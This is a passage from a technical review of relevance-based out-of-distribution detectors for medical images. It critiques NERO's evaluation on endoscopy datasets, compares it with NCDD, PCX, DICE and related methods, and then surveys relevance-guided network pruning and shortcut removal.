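Chhetri and colleagues also chose *K* in a way that favours NERO. In their published response to reviewers at MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that published the paper, they say they tried all values of *K*, found that two fifths to three fifths of the units worked well (about 205 to 307 units for ResNet-18), and reported the best result. The choice probably did not help much, because performance was stable over a wide range of values. But even a small benefit could matter for DeiT-S on GastroVision, where NERO's FPR95 is only 1.6 points lower than ViM's.

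The images may make the Kvasir-v2 task easier than finding an unknown disease. Two of its five OOD classes show dyed tissue, so a detector could recognise many of those 2,000 images by colour alone. Simula, the Norwegian research institute that hosts the dataset, notes that images in some classes have a green inset showing the endoscope's position. A detector could use this as a shortcut if the inset is more common in some classes than others. Results for each OOD class would help check this, but the paper reports only totals.

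The two datasets are also not fully independent, because some of the images in each come from the same hospital. For seven classes that appear in both, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) removed 152 of GastroVision's 2,150 images as near-duplicates of Kvasir images. Chhetri and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset separately, so these duplicates do not put test images into the training data, but they make success on the second dataset weaker evidence that NERO would work at other hospitals.

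### What the bias term measures

The first version of the paper claimed that bias relevance had "strong discriminative power" for OOD detection. One reviewer found this puzzling, since the method was supposed to compare the relevances of neurons, and asked for results without the bias term. Chhetri and colleagues replied that the bias relevance was informative but no better than the neurons' relevance, and that including it consistently improved the results, mainly by reducing FPR95. They promised to add the experiments to the final version. The published paper is worded more cautiously but does not include them.

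Whether the bias relevance can be informative depends on the start value ŷₖ. The paper describes ŷₖ only as the "network predictions", which could be logits or probabilities.

If it means logits, the bias relevance is the same for every image, as in the earlier three-class example, and λ times this constant is the average training distance. In the example, both images would receive 0.8 for the bias, and the sum for image 2 would be 4.0 instead of 5.2.

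Adding the same constant to every image's distance can change the final ranking, even though it leaves the ranking by S₀ unchanged. Suppose image X has a distance of 0.5 and a last factor of 0.9, while image Y has 0.8 and 0.6. Without the bias term, X scores 0.45 and Y scores 0.48. With 0.8 added to both distances, X scores 1.17 and Y scores 0.96, so X now ranks as more unusual. This happens because the constant makes the distance less important relative to the last factor. An improvement from the bias term would therefore not prove that the bias relevance contains information about the image.

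NERO behaves differently if the start values are probabilities. When the network is confident, the bias relevance is approximately the predicted class's bias divided by its logit. With a bias of 0.1, the bias relevance is about 0.01 for a logit of 10 and 0.02 for a logit of 5. The bias term would therefore tend to flag images whose highest logit is low, much as MaxLogit does. It would also be unstable whenever a logit is close to zero.

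Two pieces of evidence count against the use of logits. Chhetri and colleagues told the reviewers that they had plotted the bias relevance and that it helped to separate ID from OOD images, which it could not do if it were constant. When Yue and colleagues rescaled NERO's scores to run from 0 to 1, healthy and abnormal images both clustered near 0. A few very large scores, like those that probabilities can cause, would produce this pattern, but so would other skewed scores. The pattern alone does not affect AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on the ranking.

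A third option would be to start from a single class. An LRP tutorial from TU Berlin starts from the actual class, but an unlabelled image would require the predicted class. NERO's formula instead adds up the relevance from every class.

### Would plain activations work as well?

If NERO starts from logits, its distance is an ordinary distance between activations, with each unit's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the sum of that unit's weights. Relevance would then add no information about the image, though the multipliers could still help by giving some units more influence than others. Even if NERO starts from probabilities, relevances may not work better than activations. Chhetri and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would repeat every step on the same network with activations in place of relevances.

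The closest comparison is with an earlier method from the same research group. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *NCDD*, used the same two datasets but calculated centroids from plain activations. They argued that distance to the nearest centroid is not enough, because abnormal tissue often resembles healthy tissue. A healthy image should be close to one centroid and far from the others, while an abnormal image should be at more similar distances from all of them. Their score is

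NCDD = α · D_far − β · D_near

where D_near is the distance to the nearest centroid and D_far is the sum of the distances to the others. Low scores indicate OOD images. The weights depend on the sum of the absolute activations, ‖a‖₁:

α = log(‖a‖₁ / 10^α₁) and β = log(‖a‖₁ / 10^α₂)

Pokhrel and colleagues tuned α₁ and α₂ on artificial OOD images, which they made by replacing a rectangle in healthy images with random values and adding noise. This avoids using real abnormal images to choose the settings.

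For ResNet-18 on Kvasir-v2, the distance to the nearest centroid alone gave an FPR95 of 33.5 percent. Subtracting that distance from D_far lowered the FPR95 to 32.4 percent, and adding the weights lowered it to 30.9 percent. The simplest version, which is similar to NERO's distance but uses activations and no projection, therefore accounted for most of the performance. NERO had a lower FPR95 than all three versions, at 28.8 percent.

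However, the two papers trained their own networks, and the results of MSP show how much this matters. MSP has the same formula in both papers, so differences in its results must come from the networks or the data split. The table shows the FPR95 of each method:

| Setting | MSP in the NCDD paper | NCDD | MSP in the NERO paper | NERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 41.7 | 28.8 |
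| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.6 | 74.3 |
| DeiT, Kvasir-v2 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 19.0 |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 86.1 | 52.5 | 90.7 | 76.7 |

For ResNet-18 on Kvasir-v2, the papers report the same number of training images, learning rate and number of passes through the data. MSP's FPR95 still differed between them by almost 9 points, more than NERO's 6.6-point lead over ODIN in that setting. The DeiT results are even harder to compare, because the NCDD paper describes a network with 512 features instead of 384, trained on Kvasir-v2 for 50 passes instead of 20.

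NERO has better results than NCDD on Kvasir-v2 but worse results on GastroVision, and the same is true for AUROC. The largest gap is for DeiT on GastroVision, where NCDD accepted 52.5 percent of the abnormal images and NERO accepted 76.7 percent. Chhetri and colleagues cite NCDD, their group's earlier method, but did not include it among their ten baselines. A comparison on the same networks would have shown whether relevance improves on it.

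More evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, whose detector combines images with written class names. Their full method beat NERO's published results in all four settings, but the more relevant result is from a version that used only images. It calculated an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the features, with no relevance:

| Setting | Image-only version (AUROC / FPR95) | NERO (AUROC / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
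| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 91.5 / 30.4 | 90.8 / 28.8 |
| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 74.3 / 76.3 | 76.0 / 74.3 |
| DeiT, Kvasir-v2 | 92.1 / 22.9 | 92.7 / 19.0 |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 82.5 / 60.5 | 82.0 / 76.7 |

The results are close in three settings, and the image-only version has a much lower FPR95 in the fourth. Yue and colleagues took NERO's numbers from the original paper, so this again compares different networks. Their Mahalanobis results also differ greatly from those of Chhetri and colleagues. For ResNet-18 on Kvasir-v2, Yue and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30.4 percent, while the NERO paper reports 54.1 percent. The weak Mahalanobis baseline in the NERO paper may therefore reflect the particular network more than a disadvantage of using activations.

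### Other kinds of medical image

The reviewers also objected that Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO only on endoscopy images. One of the conference's meta-reviewers, who make the final recommendation, wrote that the method could not yet be called "generic". Chhetri and colleagues added "in Gastrointestinal Imaging" to the title, but replied that they expected similar results in other medical fields.

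A later paper with the same first author found otherwise. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, proposed a new detector and compared it with NERO and 11 others on three datasets. One was Kvasir-v2, with the same healthy and abnormal classes as before. Another contained scans of the retina, with healthy eyes and one disease as ID and two other conditions as OOD. The last contained microscope images of bowel tissue, with two cancer-related tissue types as OOD. The cells again give AUROC and FPR95:

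| Method | Kvasir-v2 | Retina | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERO | 76.6 / 55.3 | 76.8 / 49.6 | 74.4 / 83.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.1 / 40.7 | 90.2 / 28.5 | 93.5 / 26.4 |
| MSP | 51.0 / 97.2 | 51.8 / 96.4 | 92.2 / 32.4 |

Mahalanobis distance on plain features beat NERO on all three datasets. On bowel tissue, NERO was by far the worst of the 13 methods, and the next worst had an AUROC of 88.8 percent. A lack of data for calculating the centroids cannot explain this result, because the dataset had 75,237 training images.

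NERO also did much worse on Kvasir-v2 than in the original paper, where it reached an AUROC of 92.7 percent with DeiT-S. The new network was a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of endoscopy images instead of everyday photographs. The change hurt other methods even more, and MSP fell to chance level. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* does not explain NERO's results or report which *K* it used, so better settings might have helped. But three members of the original team worked on the new study, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is less likely.

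### Relevance maps of healthy and abnormal images

Chhetri and colleagues call NERO explainable because one can inspect the units behind the relevance scores. They chose the four channels with the highest relevance for a healthy class and used Concept Relevance Propagation to draw a heatmap for each. They then compared the heatmaps for a correctly classified healthy image with those for an abnormal image that NERO had flagged, pairing the pylorus with a polyp and the Z-line with ulcerative colitis. The relevance was strong and concentrated around the landmark in the healthy images, but weaker and more spread out in the abnormal ones.

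For each pair, they also plotted every channel's average relevance in the healthy and abnormal classes, sorting the channels by their healthy-class average. The two curves differed clearly.

Part of this difference follows from how Chhetri and colleagues made the comparison. The four channels with the highest relevance for the pylorus will probably have lower relevance in almost any other kind of image, including another healthy landmark. Sorting channels by the healthy class's average also guarantees a smooth curve for that class and an irregular one for any other. They then smoothed only the abnormal curve with a moving average, which flattens its peaks. The comparison would be fairer if they chose and sorted the channels using one set of healthy images and plotted another set.

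The maps also explain only part of the score, because NERO flags an image based on a distance in the projected space, a bias term and the activations of the least relevant units. The maps cover only the four most relevant channels, so they cannot show what in the image activated the least relevant units. They also do not show which channels moved the image away from its nearest centroid.

Another weakness of the pair with ulcerative colitis is that the disease affects the colon, far from the Z-line, so the two images differ in anatomy as well as health. One reviewer suggested comparing classes that are easy to confuse. Esophagitis and the healthy Z-line would be a good choice, because Pokhrel and colleagues found that their features overlap considerably and that feature-based detectors have trouble telling them apart.

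## Other detectors built on neuron contributions, and explanations of detectors

Several detectors before NERO also computed the score that flags an image from neurons' contributions to an output, or from closely related gradients. Other work takes an existing detector and divides its score among neurons, pixels or concepts to find out why it flagged an image. These uses are separate, because a detector can be accurate without anyone having checked why, and a clear explanation of its score does not make it accurate.

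### Removing small contributions

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, started from the observation that a class's logit normally depends on only some of the units in the feature layer, while an unfamiliar image can also activate many of the others. These units add noise to the logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate. DICE computes each unit's average contribution to each class over the training images:

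vⱼₖ = average of aⱼwⱼₖ

This is the unit's average relevance under LRP-0 when the start value is the logit of class *k*. DICE keeps the weights with the largest averages, sets the others to zero and recalculates the logits of a new image. It then calculates the energy score from these logits and flags the image if the score is low. The classifier still uses all its weights to choose a label, so its accuracy does not change.

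Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 to a class and an average activation of 0.2, so it contributes 0.1 to the class's logit on average. If an unfamiliar image raises the unit's activation to 8, it contributes 4, and the image may look like a typical member of the class. DICE would probably have removed this weight.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ordinary energy score gave an average FPR95 of 58.4 percent over four sets of unfamiliar photographs. DICE lowered this to 34.8 percent, ReAct, which caps large activations, lowered it to 31.4 percent, and the two together lowered it to 27.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, DICE did better than ReAct, with 49.7 percent compared with 62.3 percent.

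Because the averages keep their signs, the method first removes the weights through which a unit most strongly opposes a class. Removing only the lowest tenth significantly improved results on CIFAR-100, which Sun and Li attribute to the high variance of these contributions on unfamiliar images.

DICE treats the effect of weakly contributing units on the logits as noise and removes it, while NERO multiplies its score by their activations because these may indicate an unfamiliar input. Both could be right, since activity that adds noise to the logits can be informative when measured separately. Like DICE, LINe (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) restricts the calculation to important neurons, which it chooses by Shapley value.

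### Gradients and coverage

GradNorm, one of NERO's baselines, measures how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution and, as Chhetri and colleagues describe it, uses the size of the resulting gradients as its score. For the output layer, the calculation is short. If the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the output, the gradient for the weight from neuron *j* to class *k* is aⱼ(pₖ − 1/C), where C is the number of classes. The absolute gradients then add up to

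(Σⱼ |aⱼ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|)

In the earlier three-class example, the activations add up to 3.5 and the probabilities' deviations from one third add up to about 0.51. Their product gives a score of about 1.8. The score is high when the units are active and the prediction is confident. Units with the same activation affect the score equally, even if they contribute differently to the chosen class, so GradNorm does not use the pattern of contributions that NERO compares.

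GAIA (2023) looks for abnormal patterns in gradient-based attributions. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) records how densely the training images cover each part of each neuron's activation range. It treats an image as unfamiliar if many neurons fall in parts of their ranges that the training images rarely reached.

### Comparing relevance with class prototypes

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced the closest predecessor of NERO, a method called PCX (Prototypical Concept-based Explanations). It works in three steps:

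1. For each training image of a class, propagate relevance from that class's output to a chosen layer with LRP-ε, and combine it into one number per channel.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting lists. The model describes them as one or more clusters, each with its own average and covariance matrix. The averages are the class's prototypes, such as flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen close up.
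3. Compute a new image's list for the predicted class and its log-likelihood under that class's model. A low likelihood flags the image.

A simpler version, PCX-E, uses the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class. With one prototype per class, as in the OOD experiments, this distance closely resembles the one in NERO. Unlike PCX-E, NERO sums relevance over all classes, shortens the lists by principal component analysis and uses the nearest centroid of any class.

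PCX used neuron-level relevance for OOD detection in a paper posted in November 2023, 19 months before NERO, so Chhetri and colleagues are incorrect when they write that NERO does this "for the first time". They cite an earlier paper on Concept Relevance Propagation by members of the group that developed PCX, but not PCX itself. NERO adds the bias term, the factor for the least relevant units and the application to endoscopy.

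Dreyer and colleagues also ran a test that is missing from the NERO paper, in which they replaced relevances with activations and left the rest of the method unchanged. They used groups of eight related ImageNet classes, such as kinds of cat, and measured how well each class's model could recognise images of the other classes as outliers. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over several layers:

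| Contents of the lists | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP-ε) | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Mean activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Highest activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Relevance has a large advantage here, but the outliers belonged to classes that the network had learned. Relevance for a class depends on the network's weights to that class. If each image's relevance starts from its own class, the lists for a lynx and a tiger can differ even where their activations are similar. This helps less with a truly unfamiliar image, because the classifier assigns it to a known class and relevance then uses that class's weights.

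In the OOD experiments, the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets, such as photographs of scenes and textures. The table gives the average AUROC over the same three networks and four unfamiliar datasets:

| Method | 200 bird species | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX-E | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
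| PCX with Gaussians | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX was best only for the birds, and the energy score, which uses only the logits, was best on the other two. The Mahalanobis detector is the closest to PCX without relevance, since it measures distances between activations in the same layer, but its results were erratic. With the VGG-16 trained on birds, its AUROC was 92.1 percent for textures but 16.9 percent for one set of scenes, so it scored most of those scenes as more familiar than the birds. PCX's lead over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that relevance improves detection, as is NERO's lead over its own weak Mahalanobis baseline.

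### Detecting unfamiliar colours

In a larger comparison, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 40 detectors, including most of these methods but not NERO. Working mostly with photographs of skin lesions, they trained classifiers on images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether the detectors flagged images that contained them. Most detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesions. The name refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

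The table gives the AUROC for ink marks in percent. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in a hidden layer.

| Method | ResNet-18, red ink | ResNet-18, other ink | ViT-B/32, red ink | ViT-B/32, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 75.6 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| KNN | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| DICE | 69.0 | 71.3 | 67.9 | 67.7 |
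| GradNorm | 75.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| GAIA | 68.9 | 65.6 | 34.8 | 31.2 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 39.6 | 37.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

PCX does about as well as Mahalanobis with the ResNet but much worse with the transformer, so its use of relevance gives no general advantage here. The ranking is somewhat unfair, because Anthony and colleagues used the test results to choose each method's best settings separately for each kind of mark. With ResNet-18, they chose from 330 settings for KNN, 21 for PCX, and one each for GAIA and neuron activation coverage.

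The ink results also depend on very few red marks, since only 22 images contained red ink alone. There were many more colour charts, 947 in colours similar to the lesions and 1,186 in other colours, but the gap between the two groups' scores was smaller. PCX scored 95.2 percent on the similar charts and 94.5 percent on the others. When Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts, it scored 92.9 percent on those they matched to the lesions and 88.7 percent on those they turned black.

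An experiment on chest X-rays gives the best evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect. The classifiers had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and a Mahalanobis detector found bright squares added to the images better than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, the detector became better at finding dark squares.

On the lesion images, the average gap between similar and dissimilar colours was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. By the study's definition, NERO would be confidence-based, because it uses only the feature layer and the output. Neuron activation coverage, which the study classes as feature-based, also uses the layer just before the output, and its gap was small too. Detectors with a small gap can still perform poorly. On charts with colours similar to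 the lesions, all 13 confidence-based detectors scored between 50 and 76 percent, compared with 96.7 for Mahalanobis.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the gap to Mahalanobis distance giving less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. In the layer they examined, colour differences lay mostly along these directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour raised the method's AUROC for the other inks from 63.6 to 75.8 percent and hardly changed the result for red. Removing ten lowered both results below 60 percent. The explanation is probably incomplete, because KNN had an even larger gap although it does not give high-variance directions less weight.

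NERO keeps the directions with the most variance and does not shrink them, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect the same weakness in NERO. But the results show that an unusual colour can be hard to detect, which is relevant to the dyed tissue in Kvasir-v2. Size also matters, since detectors recognised large colour charts almost perfectly whatever their colour.

### Selecting channels by variance

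Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, also found high-variance features useful. They looked for "anomaly-sensitive neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested them on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. They selected the 100 channels in one layer whose activations varied most on 64 normal images. They then used only these channels to compare each patch of a new image with its nearest normal patch, and took the largest difference as the visual part of the anomaly score. A smaller part of the score came from how well the patches matched a text description of an abnormal object.

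The image-level AUROC was 94.7 percent with these channels and 81.6 percent with 100 random channels from the same layer. The choice of channels therefore matters, but this result does not show that the chosen ones are specifically sensitive to defects, since Li and colleagues selected them without any defective images. High-variance channels may simply carry more information about the image. The method also does not use relevance, because it ranks channels by how much they vary, not by their contribution to an output. Li and colleagues found that 100 channels worked better than 50 or than 150 or more, but they chose this number using MVTec-AD itself.

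### Propagating relevance from an anomaly score

Heatmaps for a class explain the classifier, but a detector has its own output. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, propagated relevance from the anomaly score itself. They wrote three kinds of detector as networks with up to three stages, which extract features, measure distances and combine the distances into one score. Relevance passes back through the stages in reverse order:

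- Combining distances: a density estimator compares the image with many training images and takes a soft minimum of the squared distances. A Taylor expansion divides the score among these distances.
- Measuring distances: a squared distance is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension receives its own term, (aⱼ − μⱼ)², multiplied by a constant from the previous step.
- Extracting features: ordinary LRP carries the relevance to the pixels, provided that the detector measures distance from the origin.

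The middle step also works for the distance in NERO. In the earlier example, image 2 was at (1.5, −1) and its nearest centroid at (4, 1). The squared distance is 6.25 + 4 = 10.25, so the first direction accounts for 61 percent of it. The projection is linear, which makes it possible to continue to the units. If mⱼ is the class's average relevance for unit *j*, the unit's share of the squared distance is

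(rⱼ − mⱼ) · Σ_d P_jd (q_d − μ_d)

The sum runs over the directions *d* that NERO keeps, and the shares of all units add up to the squared distance. These shares would show which units moved the image away from its centroid.

Kauffmann and colleagues used their explanations to look for detectors that are right for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's gestures. They compared each detector's AUROC with the cosine similarity between its heatmaps and the annotated defects, and called the difference its Clever Hans score. Some of the largest differences on MVTec-AD were these, in percent:

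| Detector and object | AUROC | Heatmap similarity | What an example heatmap highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | The grain, more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | Fine detail near the edge, not the contamination in the centre |
| Deep one-class model, zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | The edge of the fabric, not the open zip |

The Clever Hans score helps find suspicious cases, but its size is hard to interpret because cosine similarity has no fixed baseline like the 50 percent AUROC of a random detector. A heatmap can also match an annotation poorly because the propagation rule is inaccurate or because only part of the defect affected the score.

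A mathematical argument supports the density estimator's heatmaps. As the number of pixels grows, distances between different pairs of images become more similar, and the score reduces to roughly the squared distance from the average training image, apart from a constant. Wood grain differs from that average in every picture, so it can outweigh a few small holes. More training images would not fix this, because it comes from the form of the detector. Kauffmann and colleagues found that combining different detectors gave better results than the individual ones.

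### Explaining a detector with concepts

PCX can explain its decisions by subtracting the prototype from the image's relevance list. In one photograph classified as a flamingo, water had more relevance than in the prototype and the colour red had less. The same subtraction can explain a failure. PCX accepted a blurry scene as a "Windsor tie" because a channel for blur was highly relevant both to the picture and to one of the class's prototypes. Many training images of ties were low-resolution, so the mistake revealed a flaw in the classifier as well as in the detector.

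Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, developed a method for detectors whose internal workings are unknown. It learns a set of concepts, which are directions in a hidden layer, and describes each image by how strongly it matches them. A small network then reconstructs the layer's features from these concept scores, and the classifier and detector run on the reconstruction. If they behave as before, the concepts contain most of the information that the detector needs. Choi and colleagues measure this as

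detection completeness = (AUROC with the reconstruction − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86, for example, the completeness is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. The method also favours concepts whose scores differ clearly between images the detector accepts and those it flags.

In one example, a classifier labelled a set of images "dolphin". The concepts that best separated accepted from flagged images included one resembling dolphin skin and one resembling the wavy surface of the sea. The detector accepted images whose concept scores were close to the average for real dolphins and flagged those whose scores were far from it. A user can see from these scores whether a wrongly accepted image had features resembling a dolphin or only the sea.

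Choi and colleagues found that concepts learned only to explain the classifier could not be used directly to explain the detector. This is a reason for caution about NERO's heatmaps, which show relevance for the classifier's output. Choi and colleagues' method is limited by its need for a set of unfamiliar images to learn the concepts. It also favours concepts that separate the two groups, so a clear separation is partly a result of the training. Completeness compares only overall AUROC. Two scores can have the same AUROC but make mistakes on different images, so high completeness does not guarantee that the concepts explain any particular decision.

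## Pruning networks and removing shortcuts with per-neuron relevance

Relevance can also guide changes to the classifier itself, which the detectors described so far leave unchanged. Pruning makes the network smaller by removing units that contribute little. Correcting a shortcut means suppressing units that rely on misleading cues, even though they may contribute a lot to the prediction.

### Removing the least relevant units

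Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, proposed LRP relevance as a criterion for pruning. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some reference images, such as ten per class.
2. Propagate relevance from each image's correct class and add up each filter's relevance over all positions.
3. Average over the images and remove the filters with the lowest averages, 5 percent of the original number at a time.
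4. Retrain the smaller network if there is enough data, then repeat from step 2.

They use the z⁺ rule and start the propagation from 1 instead of the logit, so that every reference image counts equally however confident the network is. Each layer's relevances then add up to the same total, which makes filters in different layers comparable. The other criteria they tested had to be normalised layer by layer, because otherwise pruning sometimes removed so many filters from one layer that the input was cut off from the output.

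Those other criteria were the size of a filter's weights, the size of its gradient, and a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the loss would change without it. The table gives test accuracy in percent after pruning with retraining:

| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Relevance | Weight | Gradient | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.6 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
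| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower | 70% | 82.3 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-50, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.3 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 |

Relevance did best in every row, but mostly by a small margin, because retraining repairs much of the damage from a poor choice of what to prune. The gaps were much larger without retraining. Yeom and colleagues reduced networks trained on ImageNet to three randomly chosen classes, using ten images of each. With ResNet-18, relevance's largest leads at any pruning rate were 48 percentage points over weights, 62 over Taylor and 64 over gradients.

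Pruning a network does not always make it much faster. Pruning by relevance removed mostly filters in the later layers, but the computation a convolution needs also depends on the size of its feature maps, which are larger in the early layers. After losing 55 percent of its filters, the VGG-16 for scenes still needed 6.9 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 15.5 billion before pruning and 4.7 billion after Taylor pruning.

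The Taylor criterion's poor results are surprising, because it is closely related to LRP-0. It estimates to first order how much setting a unit to zero changes the loss, which amounts to gradient times activation with the loss as the start value. When the network is confident and correct, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, so the image hardly affects the ranking. With only ten images per class, a few uncertain ones could dominate the ranking, but a start value of 1 prevents this.

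Yeom and colleagues did not test activation as a pruning criterion. It would probably do badly, since it predicted the effect of removing a filter poorly in the experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues.

### The best rule for pruning

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, searched for propagation rules that suit pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers, tried different rules in each group, and scored every combination by its average accuracy over 20 pruning rates from 0 to 95 percent. They did not retrain the pruned networks. The table shows the percentage of units they could remove while keeping 95 percent of the original accuracy on three ImageNet classes, with a margin of about 3 points:

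| Network and units | Tuned LRP | Rule of Yeom and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| ViT-B/16, neurons in linear layers | 57 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| ViT-B/16, attention heads | 66 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

These figures depend on the small number of classes. With all 1,000 classes, only a few percent of the filters in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 could be removed before accuracy fell. The transformer could lose about 20 percent of its units.

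For convolutional networks, using LRP-ε in every convolutional layer was among the best choices for pruning, even though the rule tends to give noisy heatmaps. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in the middle of a network than at the pixels, and that summing a channel's relevance over all positions cancels more of the noise. For the transformer, rules designed to give faithful heatmaps allowed them to remove 51 percent of the attention heads, while plain LRP-ε allowed 64 percent. So a good score on a pixel test is not enough reason to choose a rule for ranking units.

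They also found that removing the filters closest to zero first worked better than removing the most negative ones first. This makes sense, because strongly negative filters help the network rule out classes.

### A failure on ResNet-50

An independent test of pruning with LRP gave mixed results. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, pruned several networks without retraining and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage of parameters removed. On ResNet-18 with ten classes of small photographs, LRP scored 65.6, compared with 25.0 for random removal and 26.0 for removal based on weights. On ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, LRP scored 18.2, compared with 30.8 for random removal.

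Integrated gradients and conductance also did worse than random on ResNet-50, so the problem is not specific to LRP. Bauvin and colleagues attribute it to scores that are too specific to single classes. The way they removed units may also matter. Setting a filter to zero leaves its channel in place, but deleting it from a residual network requires deleting the matching channels in every layer connected to it by a skip connection, so removing an irrelevant filter can remove relevant ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, since ResNet-18 has skip connections too.

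Their own method, C-SWAP, does not use relevance. It works back from the output, cuts one unit's outgoing connections at a time, and measures how the probability of the correct class changes on 128 images per class. If the unit is not important, the method deletes it before testing the next one. C-SWAP scored 72.1 on ResNet-18 and 80.3 on ResNet-50. A version that used the same measurements but ranked all the units once scored only 42.3 on ResNet-50, so much of the advantage comes from testing each unit in the network left after earlier deletions. If two units are duplicates, for example, the second becomes important once the first is deleted. The method is slow, taking about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 units.

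Other recent work extends relevance-based pruning to new kinds of model. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) addresses networks that locate objects, and lists related methods that use relevance to decide how precisely to store each weight or which filters to skip for a given image.

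### Low averages and rare classes

Averaging over reference images can hide a unit that matters for only a few of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a rare disease. A unit with a relevance of 5 on those images and 0 on the others averages 0.05, while a unit with a relevance of 0.1 on every image averages 0.1. Pruning by average relevance would remove the disease unit first, although this could lower the disease logit by 5 on those images. The damage would barely change overall accuracy, as in the ski resort experiment by Bau and colleagues.

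Using the same number of images per class helps, but positive and negative values can still cancel. The "opposing" unit in the earlier class profiles had average relevances of 0.6 for the pylorus, 0.6 for the Z-line and −1.2 for the cecum, which add up to zero. Taking the absolute value of the overall average, as Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues do, would rank this unit first for removal. Removing it would raise the cecum's logit by 1.8 relative to the other two in a typical image. A safer score is the largest absolute value among the class averages.

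C-SWAP tests each unit's effect on every class separately. When Bauvin and colleagues pooled the classes into one test, the method removed too many units and lost important information. C-SWAP keeps a unit only if it has a significant effect on at least one class and its average effect over all images is beneficial. It would therefore delete a unit that helps a rare class but does slightly more harm to the rest.

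Pruning could also weaken a detector such as NERO, whose score includes the activations of the least relevant units. Pruning removes those units first, and an unfamiliar image might have activated them.

### The watermark on the safe

A unit can be highly relevant and still be worth removing. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that VGG-16 had correctly classified as a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a watermark. They ranked the filters of a late layer by their relevance inside this band. The images that most activated the top filters contained white strokes, while the images in which these filters were most relevant showed that the network used them mainly for written characters.

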